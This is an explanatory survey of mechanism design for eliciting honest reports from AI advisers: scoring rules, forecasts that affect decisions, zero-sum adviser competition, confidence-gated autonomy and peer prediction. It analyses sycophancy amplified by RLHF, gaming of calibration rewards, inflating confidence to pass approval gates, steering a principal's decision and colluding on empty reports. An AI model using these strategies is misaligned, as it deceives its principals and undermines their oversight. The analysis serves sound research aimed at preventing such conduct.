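# Debate and adviser-based mechanisms for eliciting truthful information from AI systems, and the incentive conditions they need

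## Why an adviser with better information may not tell the truth

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. Economists developed it for auctions, regulation and the sharing of public costs. AI safety researchers have since adopted it, along with related ideas from computer science, because people now ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check. Their proposals include scoring an AI system's forecasts against later events, comparing the reports of several systems, having two systems debate before a judge, and requiring answers in a form that a weaker checker can verify. Each proposal is meant to make truthful reporting the most rewarding option for the system, and each works only under certain incentive conditions.

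A company that runs its orders and billing on an old database wants to move them to a new one over a weekend, and it asks an AI adviser whether the migration will succeed. The adviser has read the code, the logs and the migration plan, far more than the company's engineers could read by Friday, and it estimates a 40% chance of success. The company is the principal, the party that designs the scheme and acts on the advice. It can read the adviser's answer but cannot check the plan. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) uses a production migration like this as its running example of paid advice.

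### Paying for approval and paying for confidence

Suppose the company gives the adviser one point each time a manager approves of its answer. The manager hopes the migration will go ahead, and would approve of a favorable answer eight times in ten and an unfavorable one five times in ten. Whatever the adviser found in the logs, it expects 0.8 points from saying "it will succeed" and 0.5 from saying "it will probably fail".

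Companies train chatbots in roughly this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training pushes the chatbot toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to endorse a user's false belief. In an idealized version of the training, a response y that had probability π₀(y) beforehand ends up with probability

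π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where r(y) is its reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Agreement with the false belief rises exactly when the factor exp(β · r) is larger on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. If the push is gentle, this comes down to which group has the higher average reward. An adviser that began evenly split between the two answers about the migration would give the favorable one 82% of the time at β = 5 and 95% of the time at β = 10, although the manager's approval rates differ by only three in ten.

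To measure how often real reward models favor agreement over accuracy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and sampled 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the corrections the higher average score on most prompts, but scored the agreeing responses higher on roughly 30–40%. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers then made sycophancy more common on that 30–40% of prompts and less common on the rest.

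The underlying human judgments seem to favor agreement even more weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one widely used dataset, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. It also varied greatly with who was judging. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while the annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values, slightly disfavored it. A weak average preference can still do damage, because training amplifies any gap on a given question, and a principal who cannot check the plan also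 cannot tell which kind of question it has asked. OpenAI faced this problem publicly in April 2025, when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o so flattering that it was unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

If the manager rewards firm answers, the adviser does best to report 95% whatever it believes. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) notes that preference data often favor confident writing over correct answers. Rewarding only accuracy also discourages the adviser from admitting doubt. Suppose the adviser earns one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one or for "I can't tell". With its 40% estimate of success, it expects 0.6 points from saying "it will fail" and zero from admitting doubt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the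 persistence of confident falsehoods in language models partly to this kind of scoring. The reward also does not depend on how sure the model says it is, yet *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that other software often routes answers by their stated confidence, so a confident mistake passes through the filter.

A principal might respond by rewarding the adviser for stating confidence that matches its accuracy, as well as for being accurate. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some rewards of this kind give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If asked when the migration will finish, the adviser could give a date it knows is impossible, state zero confidence in it, and receive the full reward for calibration.

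### The parts of a mechanism

Leonid Hurwicz, whose work began the field of mechanism design, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize Hurwicz shared, gives this history. In the migration, the adviser has private information, its 40% estimate and the findings behind it, and sends a report. The principal makes a decision, such as whether to go ahead or postpone. An evaluator, who may or may not be the principal, then produces a label, which is the result or verdict against which it scores the report. The label is the manager's mark under pay for approval, and whether the new database was taking orders on Monday under pay for accuracy. The reward depends on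 the report and the label, and sometimes on the decision as well.

In Della Penna's model, the adviser gains this reward plus whatever it gets directly from the decision. A vendor bidding to do the migration, for example, has a direct stake in the decision. The model also separates a report's influence on the decision, which is intended, from its influence on the label, which Della Penna calls leakage. Any leakage lets the adviser influence how its own report is scored.

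When the adviser is an AI system, "reward" can mean a number that a training algorithm uses to make high-scoring behavior more likely, or something the system receives in use, such as a payment to its operator or permission to act. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model both as a schedule that assigns a payoff to each action, where training can set intermediate payoffs and permissions only allow or forbid an action. They also stress that a system's preferences emerge from training in ways its developers cannot infer from the rewards. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a system trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say, which differs from the correct answer only on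 code whose faults the engineer would miss. An incentive condition on rewards therefore constrains what training or payment favors, which may not be what the system pursues.

### Incentive compatibility and the kinds of equilibrium

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is a best choice for the adviser. Write s for the adviser's private information and u for its total gain. The condition is that, for every s and every other report r′ it could send,

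E[u(truthful report) | s] ≥ E[u(r′) | s].

Rules that look reasonable can easily reward lying. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, considers a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 from a low-value buyer or $50 from a high-value one, an average of $30. If the seller claims $80 instead, the low-value buyer won't buy but the high-value buyer pays $90, which raises the average to $45.

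Myerson fixes this by letting the trade go through only five times in six when one party is eager and the other reluctant, at a price the reluctant one is just willing to accept. The seller then makes $33.33 on average whether he lies or tells the truth, so he gains nothing by lying. But one time in twelve, the two fail to make a trade that would have helped them both.

Myerson's definition of incentive compatibility requires obedience as well as honesty, since people may also shirk or ignore instructions. Of the two, only honesty is at issue when an AI adviser just answers the question, but obedience matters too if the adviser then carries out the migration.

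Whether a report is a best choice can depend on what others do, and economists use several notions of equilibrium to settle the matter.

A **dominant strategy** is best whatever the other players do. Suppose three departments must share a migration costing 100. It goes ahead only if their stated values add up to more than 100, and each department then pays 100 minus what the other two stated. If a department values the migration at 30 and the others state 80, it pays 20 and gains 10. If the others state 60, the migration doesn't go ahead when the department answers honestly, and exaggerating could only make it pay 40 for something worth 30. The department never gains by stating a false figure, so honesty is a dominant strategy. This is the Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after two economists who published it in the early 1970s. Its payments generally do not add up to the cost, and the Royal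 Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that in quite general settings the only dominant-strategy mechanism is a dictatorship. That is why much of the field settled for weaker guarantees.

In a **Nash equilibrium**, no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the company pays two equally informed advisers whenever their answers match, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to answer honestly, but it is also one for both to always say "it will succeed". When players have private information, as in Myerson's sale, economists use the Bayesian version, in which each player's strategy is best on average over what the others might know.

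In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one player commits first and the others respond. If the company announces that it will accept only a plan that runs on a full copy of the database, an adviser who wants acceptance does best to supply a plan that runs. But Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, prove that if the party seeking acceptance commits first instead, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the right answer, because the checker would use any such information against it.

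### The revelation principle

The revelation principle narrows the search for mechanisms, because whatever any mechanism achieves in equilibrium, some incentive-compatible mechanism that simply asks people for their private information can achieve too. The proof uses a mediator who misreports on the adviser's behalf, so that, in Myerson's words, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". For example, suppose that under an existing scheme, advisers who believe the probability is 40% do best by reporting 70%. A new mediator asks for the adviser's belief, hears 40%, enters 70% into the old scheme and applies the result. If the adviser could gain by telling the mediator something else, it could also have gained under the old scheme by reporting something other than 70%, which contradicts the assumption that 70% was its best report.

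The adviser is now candid, but the principal makes the same decision as before and is no better off. The revelation principle therefore narrows the designer's search for a mechanism without guaranteeing that a good one exists. It also assumes a mediator whom everyone can trust to follow the announced rules. And it concerns only one chosen equilibrium. The same mechanism may have worse ones, like the one where both advisers always say yes, and a separate branch of the field, implementation theory, developed to deal with them. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues prove for AI systems, a capable system can pass for a weak one but not the reverse.

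### Truthful and honest, complete and sound

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it states what the adviser considers most probable given what it has observed. If the adviser puts the migration's chance of success at 40%, "it will fail" is the honest answer, but it is untruthful if the migration succeeds. An adviser that said "it will succeed" to please the manager would then have been truthful by luck. Mechanism designers often write "truthful" for both, which does little harm when the report concerns the adviser's own estimate but is a problem when it concerns the database. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, because its best guesses are then always right. For a less capable or less informed system, a scheme that rewards true answers encourages honesty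 only to the extent that the adviser's best guess also gives it the best chance of being right.

Another pair of terms, complete and sound, comes from the theory of computation and describes the evaluator's procedure. For the claim "this plan will work", the procedure is complete if some adviser could get the claim accepted whenever it is true, and sound if no adviser, however clever, can get it accepted when it is false. Neither property is enough alone, because an evaluator can be sound by rejecting every plan or complete by accepting every plan. If the procedure has both, the company need not care about the adviser's motives as long as the adviser wants the claim accepted, because only a true claim can be accepted.

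The main approaches to truthful advice differ in where the evaluator gets the knowledge it lacks. In outcome scoring, the evaluator waits for the event and compares the forecast with what happened. In peer scoring, the evaluator compares the adviser's report with reports from others who have seen related evidence. Economists who study experts with a stake in the decision ask how much a decision-maker can learn from those stakes, from evidence the experts cannot fabricate, and from rivalry between them. In debate, the evaluator learns from an opposing AI adviser whose reward depends on exposing the first one's errors. In prover-verifier games, the evaluator relies on its own limited abilities, and the adviser must answer in a form the evaluator can check.

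## Scoring reports against outcomes the adviser cannot change

The company can wait until Monday, see whether the new database is taking orders, and pay the adviser according to how close its stated probability was to the outcome. The company needs only the outcome and a payment formula, so it doesn't have to understand the migration plan or guess what the adviser found in the logs. With a suitable formula, the adviser does best to report its honest belief, whatever that belief is, and the company needs no second adviser to check it. This holds only if the adviser cannot influence the outcome or how the company records it, and cares only about its expected payment.

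### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(r, ω) gives the adviser's reward for reporting probability r when the result is ω, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is proper if an adviser who believes the probability is p can never expect more from another report than from p itself. It is strictly proper if the adviser expects less from every other report. The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, is

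S(r, ω) = −(r − ω)².

The logarithmic score is log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it doesn't. Both are strictly proper. For Brier, the proof takes one line of algebra. An adviser who believes p expects

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report r appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise.

Suppose the engineers fix a fault in the plan and the adviser now believes the migration has a 70% chance of success. The table shows the adviser's expected score for four reports. It also includes a linear score, which is r if the migration succeeds and 1 − r if it fails.

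| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The linear score rewards the adviser for claiming certainty, even though it rises as the report gets closer to the result.

An adviser that believes p but reports r loses expected score equal to the score divergence. Under Brier this is (r − p)², so reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.04. Under the logarithmic score it is p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which is 0.15 for the same false report and infinite if the adviser claims certainty it doesn't have. In Della Penna's model of paid advice, this divergence gives the truthful-advice margin, the amount by which the expected reward for a truthful report exceeds that for the best false one. If the adviser can report only in steps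 of ten percentage points, its margin under Brier is 0.01.

Small lies carry very small penalties. Under the Brier score, shading a report by one percentage point lowers the adviser's expected payment by 0.0001, so even a weak outside incentive to shade the report will shift it a little. Multiplying all the payments by a thousand makes the penalty a thousand times larger, which helps if the outside incentive stays the same size.

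*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) starts from a geometric property that all proper scoring rules share. Let G(p) be the score that an honest adviser expects when it believes p. A rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex G, a curve that bends upward everywhere. Each report selects the line that touches the curve at that report, and the adviser's expected score is the height of that line at its true belief. The line never rises above the curve, and it meets the curve at p only if the adviser reports p, so reporting p gives the highest expected score.

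Under the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for an even chance and zero for a certainty. An honest adviser therefore has a higher expected score on predictable events than on uncertain ones. This is harmless if the adviser cannot influence which event it forecasts. If it can, it has a reason to prefer predictable events, like the adviser that offered an impossible completion date with zero confidence.

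### When the company acts on the forecast

Now the company has two migration plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.1. The company asks the adviser for both probabilities, follows the plan with the higher reported probability, and applies the Brier score to the result.

If the adviser is honest, the company chooses A and the adviser expects a score of −0.25. If the adviser instead reports a 0.05 chance of success for A and, truthfully, 0.1 for B, the company chooses B and the adviser expects −0.09. The lie about A doesn't lower the adviser's score because nobody finds out how A would have gone. The company's chance of success drops from 50% to 10%, while the adviser's record of accuracy looks better.

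Besides favoring predictable outcomes, an adviser may steer a decision toward an option whose forecast it can be paid to correct. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The market currently gives solar power a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. An honest report would lead the company to choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing because it hadn't improved the wind forecast. By claiming that wind has no chance, the expert gets the company to invest in solar and expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

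Othman and Sandholm (2010) considered a principal who always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved, as Hudson (2024) recounts in *Joint Scoring Rules*, that a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, with no extra reward for success itself, cannot ensure both that a single adviser reports honestly on the best action and that the principal takes it.

One way around the result is to stop treating outcomes alike. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the adviser to recommend an action and give a forecast for that action only, and paying it more when things go well. For instance, if the adviser forecasts success with probability r, the company could pay 2r − r² if the recommended plan succeeds and −r² if it fails. An adviser that believes the probability is p then expects 2pr − r², which is highest at r = p, where it equals p². It expects 0.25 from recommending A and 0.01 from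 recommending B, so it recommends A and reports 0.5. The company can always follow the advice. But it must be able to express its preferences as a suitable convex function of the outcome probabilities, and the method handles only one adviser. Hudson objects that preferences over all outcomes are often hard to specify, and that the forecasts for the other actions may be valuable in themselves. The company can easily set payments for success and failure, but it is harder to decide in advance what to pay for a migration that finishes on time but leaves customer records exposed.

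### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues also show that to get honest forecasts for every action, the principal must give each action some chance of being taken, whatever the advisers report. This condition, which they call full support, is necessary when a market of experts supplies the forecasts and nearly necessary with a single expert. An adviser's expected score cannot depend on its belief about an action that nobody will take, so no scoring rule can give an honest report about that action a higher expected score than every dishonest one.

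Full support is also enough, if the principal corrects the score. Let R(a) be the probability with which the principal takes action a, and r_a the adviser's forecast for it. The adviser receives

S(r_a, ω) / R(a).

An action taken one time in ten thus counts ten times as much when it is taken. On average, this extra weight cancels out the action's low probability, so the adviser expects the sum of its ordinary scores on all the actions, as if the principal had tried every one. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and the assistant gives more weight to the less likely ones, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

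Suppose the company follows the better-looking plan nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten. An honest adviser now expects −0.25 from A and −0.09 from B, a total of −0.34. If the adviser instead puts A at 0.05, it still expects −0.09 from B, but its expected score from A falls to −0.45 and its total to −0.54, because the company will occasionally try A and discover the lie.

To keep the adviser honest, the company must sometimes follow a plan it knows to be worse, which here lowers its chance of success from 50% to 46%. It can choose the worse plan less often, but then it must multiply the scores from those rare cases by more. If the probability is one in a thousand, each such score counts a thousand times. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random and may not know their own exact probabilities, and that very small probabilities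 require very large amounts of training data. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) offers a counterpoint to the full-support requirement by combining scoring rules with ideas from the Clarke–Groves family of mechanisms. Its setting is microfinance, where a lender learns only whether the people it lends to repay.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a different correction, which removes the part of the score that reflects only the outcome's uncertainty. Under the Brier score, the principal would add back p(1 − p), so that an honest adviser expects a score of zero whichever plan the company picks and has nothing to gain from steering. But the principal doesn't know p and has to estimate it. It can't use the adviser's report as the estimate, because an adviser who believed 0.1 would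 then do best to report 0.3.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

So far the adviser has cared only about its score. Boutilier studies an adviser who also gains directly from the decision. For example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it.

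Suppose the mayor books the indoor hall whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 0.5, and the forecaster then receives a kickback worth 0.1. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.4 expects a Brier score of −0.24 from an honest report. Reporting just over 0.5 lowers the expected score to −0.25 but brings in the kickback, for a total of −0.15. Boutilier's compensation rule pays a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. If 0.1 is deducted when the mayor books the hall, the false report's expected total falls back to −0.25, which is worse than the −0.24 from honesty. Boutilier proves that every proper scheme in this setting has the same form. The mayor doesn't have to announce the threshold in advance, only to promise the deduction for whichever decision she makes.

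The scheme assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event, as the choice of venue doesn't affect the rain. In the migration, this would hold for a forecast of whether a supplier will deliver new servers by Friday, but not for a forecast of whether the chosen plan will work. The scheme also assumes that the principal knows what each decision is worth to the expert. If the principal knows these values only to within δ, the expert can gain up to 2δ by lying. Because the Brier score penalizes small lies only lightly, δ = 0.01 leaves room for a misreport of up to 14 percentage points. The expert's incentive to lie is strongest near the mayor's threshold, where she is almost indifferent between the venues, so Boutilier can also bound the harm to her.

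Someone could find out how large a kickback is, but an AI system's stake in a decision is much harder to learn. Bergemann and colleagues stress that developers can't infer a system's preferences from the rewards it received in training. Even a principal who knows the stakes may have to pay the expert a lot to take part, up to the largest difference between what two decisions are worth to the expert. The scheme costs least when the expert already wants roughly what the principal wants.

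### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If the company's engineers hear that the migration will probably succeed, they may work through the weekend to make sure it does. Researchers call this performative prediction.

In an extreme case, the migration's chance of success might be 0.1 plus 0.8 times the forecast. A forecast of 0 would then leave a 10% chance of success, and a forecast of 1 would produce a 90% chance. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, meaning that it is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it. An adviser who reports 0.5 has an expected Brier score of −0.25, while reporting either 0 or 1 raises the expected score to −0.10. The adviser therefore expects the same score whether its report makes success likely or unlikely, and a worse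 score for giving the only accurate forecast.

This matches the general findings of *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023). As Hudson summarizes them, a proper scoring rule rewards an adviser for pushing events toward certainty, and the forecast with the best expected score is typically not a fixed point. A principal who understood the adviser's incentives would therefore not believe the forecast. If there are several fixed points, even an adviser restricted to accurate forecasts has a reason to pick the one that makes the event most predictable.

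It isn't obvious that a trained model would do this, because ordinary training doesn't adjust a model according to how its forecasts changed the world. Hudson lists ways it could happen anyway. A model might search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Competition between models might favor those whose forecasts come true. Or a model trained on historical data might detect, once deployed, that its forecasts have influence, and keep maximizing its score.

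### Making two advisers compete

If a forecast affects the event only through the principal's decision, the principal can ask what would happen under each possible decision. That removes the feedback but brings back the problem of the adviser who talks down plan A. Hudson's solution is to score two or more advisers against each other. With two, each receives its own proper score minus the other's, so their rewards add up to zero. For each plan, the principal believes the more optimistic adviser, then follows the plan that looks best.

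If both advisers put A at 0.05, the company chooses B, and as long as both are honest about B their scores cancel. But either one could report A truthfully at 0.5. The company would then choose A, and the honest adviser would gain 0.2025, the penalty the other incurs for misreporting 0.5 as 0.05. Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both put B at 0.8, either can switch to the true 0.1 and gain 0.49, and the company still chooses B because it acts on the more optimistic report. An adviser no longer benefits from making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both advisers' scores equally.

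Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, in every equilibrium, the principal takes its most preferred action and all the advisers report honestly on it. The principal never has to choose at random or write down its preferences. Hudson also shows that no other kind of scoring can achieve this. In experiments in a toy environment, zero-sum training improved forecast accuracy and the principal's results, and it could remove manipulative behavior that models had already learned.

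The theorem assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, an adviser that knows its rival's mistakes can gain by steering the company toward the option its rival misjudges more. Suppose the first adviser knows that A's chance is 0.5 and B's is 0.1, while its rival honestly but wrongly believes they are 0.3 and 0.45. If the first adviser tells the truth, the company chooses A, and the adviser beats its rival by 0.04. If it lowers its forecast for A to 0.3, the company chooses B, where the rival's forecast is further off, and the adviser wins by 0.12.

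The theorem also assumes that advisers care only about their scores, so two advisers that both wanted B for other reasons could agree to recommend it. And the company must be willing to ignore the more pessimistic forecast whenever its advisers disagree. Hudson acknowledges that a principal may not want to discard half its information, and proves that with two advisers it can average their forecasts instead if its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Another variant makes honesty about the rejected plans strictly best as well, but it relies even more on shared knowledge of the truth.

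### When stated confidence buys autonomy

Companies increasingly let an AI system act alone if it reports enough confidence, and send the task to a person if it doesn't. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that this arrangement undermines proper scoring. In their model, an adviser chooses an action with probability p of success and reports a confidence r. A gate approves the action with probability q(r), and the adviser's total reward is

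w_C · S(r, p) + w_A · q(r) · R,

where S(r, p) is the expected value of a strictly proper score, R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy.

The trilemma is that no adviser can always choose the most rewarding action, always report its true chance of success, and always act without human approval. This holds only if, on some tasks, the most rewarding action's chance of success is below the approval threshold. The impossibility then follows almost by definition, since an adviser that reports honestly on such a task will need approval. The reports must also be calibrated on each task separately. An adviser that succeeds on 90% of its tasks could report 90% on every one, be calibrated on average, and pass an 80% threshold each time, without showing the company which tasks to stop.

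The more informative result concerns the size of the lie. With the Brier score and a sharp threshold t, the adviser inflates its report whenever

w_A · R > w_C · (t − p)².

If the threshold is 0.8, the adviser believes 0.6 and w_C is 1, inflating the report to 0.8 lowers the adviser's expected score by 0.04. If the reward for acting alone is larger than that, the adviser does best to report exactly 0.8. If the probability of approval rises smoothly with the report, the adviser inflates by roughly w_A · R · q′(p)/(2w_C), where q′(p) is the slope of the approval probability at p, so even a small reward for autonomy distorts the report a little. The number of observations needed to detect the inflation is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so an overstatement of one percentage point takes about a hundred times as many as one of ten points.

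But false reports need not lead to bad decisions. A company that wants to approve tasks with at least a 60% chance of success, and knows that approval is worth 0.04 to the adviser, can set the threshold for reports at 0.8. Advisers who believe the chance is between 60% and 80% will report 0.8 and pass, while those who believe it is below 60% would lose more score by reporting 0.8 than approval is worth to them. Lovén and colleagues prove that this raised threshold is the best possible approval rule in their model when the value of approval is the same for every task and not too large. If approval were worth more than 0.16 in this example, some advisers below 60% would gain more from approval than they lost by claiming certainty, and no threshold could exclude them all.

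To test the predictions, Lovén and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answer 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming up to 32 times each. They estimated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and selected the answer with the highest total reward. With no reward for autonomy, choosing among 32 answers instead of taking a single one halved the Brier error. Adding a strong autonomy reward then raised the error by 41%. On questions where the model was usually wrong, with the threshold at 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Two other models showed the same pattern. The researchers did not train a model on the combined reward, and the selection formula used the correct answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reward favors inflated confidence,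 but weaker evidence that a model would learn to inflate its confidence.

Lovén and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how a model varies its reports, any reward for autonomy pushes an initially calibrated model toward higher confidence during training. If approval depends on a sharp threshold, a model that explores only small changes can still stay honest, because slightly inflating a report lowers the model's expected score without gaining approval.

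Boutilier's remedy would deduct the value of approval from the adviser's score. This restores honesty if the company knows that value, but it leaves the adviser with no net reward for acting alone. Both solutions that Lovén and colleagues propose also give up autonomy on the doubtful tasks. In one, the adviser commits in advance to handing those tasks to a competent person or system, and something outside the reward has to enforce the commitment. The other assigns the confidence report to a separate critic that earns nothing from approval. The critic has no reason to inflate its report, but it must know as much about the chance of success as the system that acts. Its errors matter most near the threshold, where a small overestimate can let a bad task through.

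## Scoring reports against other advisers' reports

If the company calls off the migration, it never learns whether the plan would have worked, so it has no outcome to score the adviser against. Other questions, such as whether the plan is well designed, have no clear outcome, and some outcomes arrive years too late to base payment on. The company can instead have several advisers review the plan separately and score each report against another adviser's. Careful readers of the same plan tend to notice the same faults, so an honest report from one helps to predict what another will say. Paying advisers for how much their reports improve that prediction can make honesty worthwhile even if nobody ever checks the plan.

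### Peer prediction

The simplest scoring rule, a point whenever two advisers' reports match, can reward lying. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004 manuscript, published 2005) shows this with an example about product reviews. Applied to the migration, its numbers make the plan equally likely to be good or bad. An adviser forms a favorable impression of 85% of good plans and 45% of bad ones, and the advisers' impressions are independent given the plan's quality. If an adviser's impression is unfavorable, the plan is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that a second adviser's impression is favorable. The first adviser therefore has a better chance of earning the point by reporting "favorable".

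In the peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues, the company takes the first adviser's report, works out how likely the second adviser is to report a favorable impression, and applies a proper scoring rule to that prediction. A report of "favorable" implies a 71% chance, and "unfavorable" implies 54%. With the logarithmic score, the first adviser receives these payments:

| First adviser's report | Second says "favorable" | Second says "unfavorable" |
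|---|---|---|
| "Favorable" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Unfavorable" | −0.62 | −0.77 |

An adviser with an unfavorable impression expects a score of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) = −0.69 from an honest report and 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) = −0.75 from a false one. An adviser with a favorable impression also expects a higher score from an honest report. The more popular answer no longer has an advantage because the company's prediction already accounts for its popularity.

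The argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule. If the second adviser is honest, the first adviser cannot influence its report, and scores best when the company's prediction of that report matches the first adviser's own belief. Only an honest report produces that prediction, provided that different impressions lead to different beliefs about what the second adviser saw. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance. The company must also know all the probabilities in the example, and the advisers must agree with them, an assumption economists call a common prior.

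The company can add a constant so that no payment is negative, and multiply the payments so that reading the plan is worth the effort. An adviser that says "favorable" without reading the plan has an expected payment of −0.656, compared with −0.632 for one that reads it and reports honestly. The difference is only 0.024, so if the effort of reading the plan is equivalent to losing one point, the company must multiply the payments by about 42.

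Advisers can also report one after another, with the company scoring each report against the next. But the last adviser then has no reason to be honest, so the one before it has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues have the last three advisers report simultaneously, and the company scores their reports against each other in a ring.

### Everyone can send the same empty report

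Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, but not a dominant strategy. If the second adviser says "favorable" about every plan, the first scores −0.34 by doing the same and −0.62 by saying "unfavorable", whatever it thinks of the plan. Always saying "favorable" is therefore an equilibrium too. It scores better than honesty, which averages −0.63, and doesn't require the advisers to read the plan. Always saying "unfavorable" is also an equilibrium, but it scores worse, at −0.77.

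Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, changes the payments so that empty reports no longer pay best, and also spares the company from having to know the prior. Each adviser gives its own answer and predicts what share of the other advisers will give each answer. Write x̄ₖ for the share who actually give answer k, ȳₖ for the geometric mean of the predictions of that share, and yₖ for the adviser's own prediction. An adviser who answers k receives

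log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

The first term rewards answers that are more common than the advisers predicted. The second, weighted by α, rewards accurate predictions.

An honest adviser can expect its answer to be surprisingly common because advisers who formed the other impression will underestimate how many agree with it. Suppose the company asks a very large number of advisers, with the same probabilities as before. If the plan is bad, 55% say "unfavorable", compared with an average prediction of 37%, so that answer scores 0.38 and "favorable" scores −0.30. If the plan is good, "unfavorable" scores −0.73 and "favorable" scores 0.22. An adviser with an unfavorable impression thinks the plan is bad with probability 0.79, so it expects to score 0.15 if it answers honestly and −0.19 if it lies.

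If everyone says "favorable" and predicts that everyone else will, the answer is no more common than predicted and they all score zero. Honest advisers average 0.08 on the first term and lose α times that amount on the second, so they score above zero as long as α is below 1. The advisers must still have a common prior, and Prelec's original version needs many advisers.

### Comparing agreement across many questions

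If the company has many plans to review, it can estimate how often two advisers would agree by habit or chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a scheme of this kind in 2013. In a simple version, an adviser gains a point if its report on a plan matches a second adviser's report on that plan, and loses a point if its report on one plan matches the second adviser's report on a different plan.

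Two honest advisers with the probabilities above agree 62.5% of the time when they report on the same plan and 54.5% of the time when they report on different plans, so each earns the difference, 0.08, on average. Two advisers who always say "favorable" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, and two who toss coins agree half the time in both, so neither pair earns anything on average. The company can use these payments without knowing the prior, as long as it knows that honest advisers agree more often about the same plan than about different ones.

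In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a related payment for language models that judge whether another model's answers are correct. They split the questions into two batches and, for each batch, count how often a pair of judges gave each combination of verdicts. If both said "correct" five times, both said "incorrect" three times, and they disagreed once in each direction, the determinant of this two-by-two table is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. For each pair, they multiply the two batches' determinants, and a judge's payment is the sum of these products over all its peers. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a row of zeros in every table, so its payment is zero whatever the others do.

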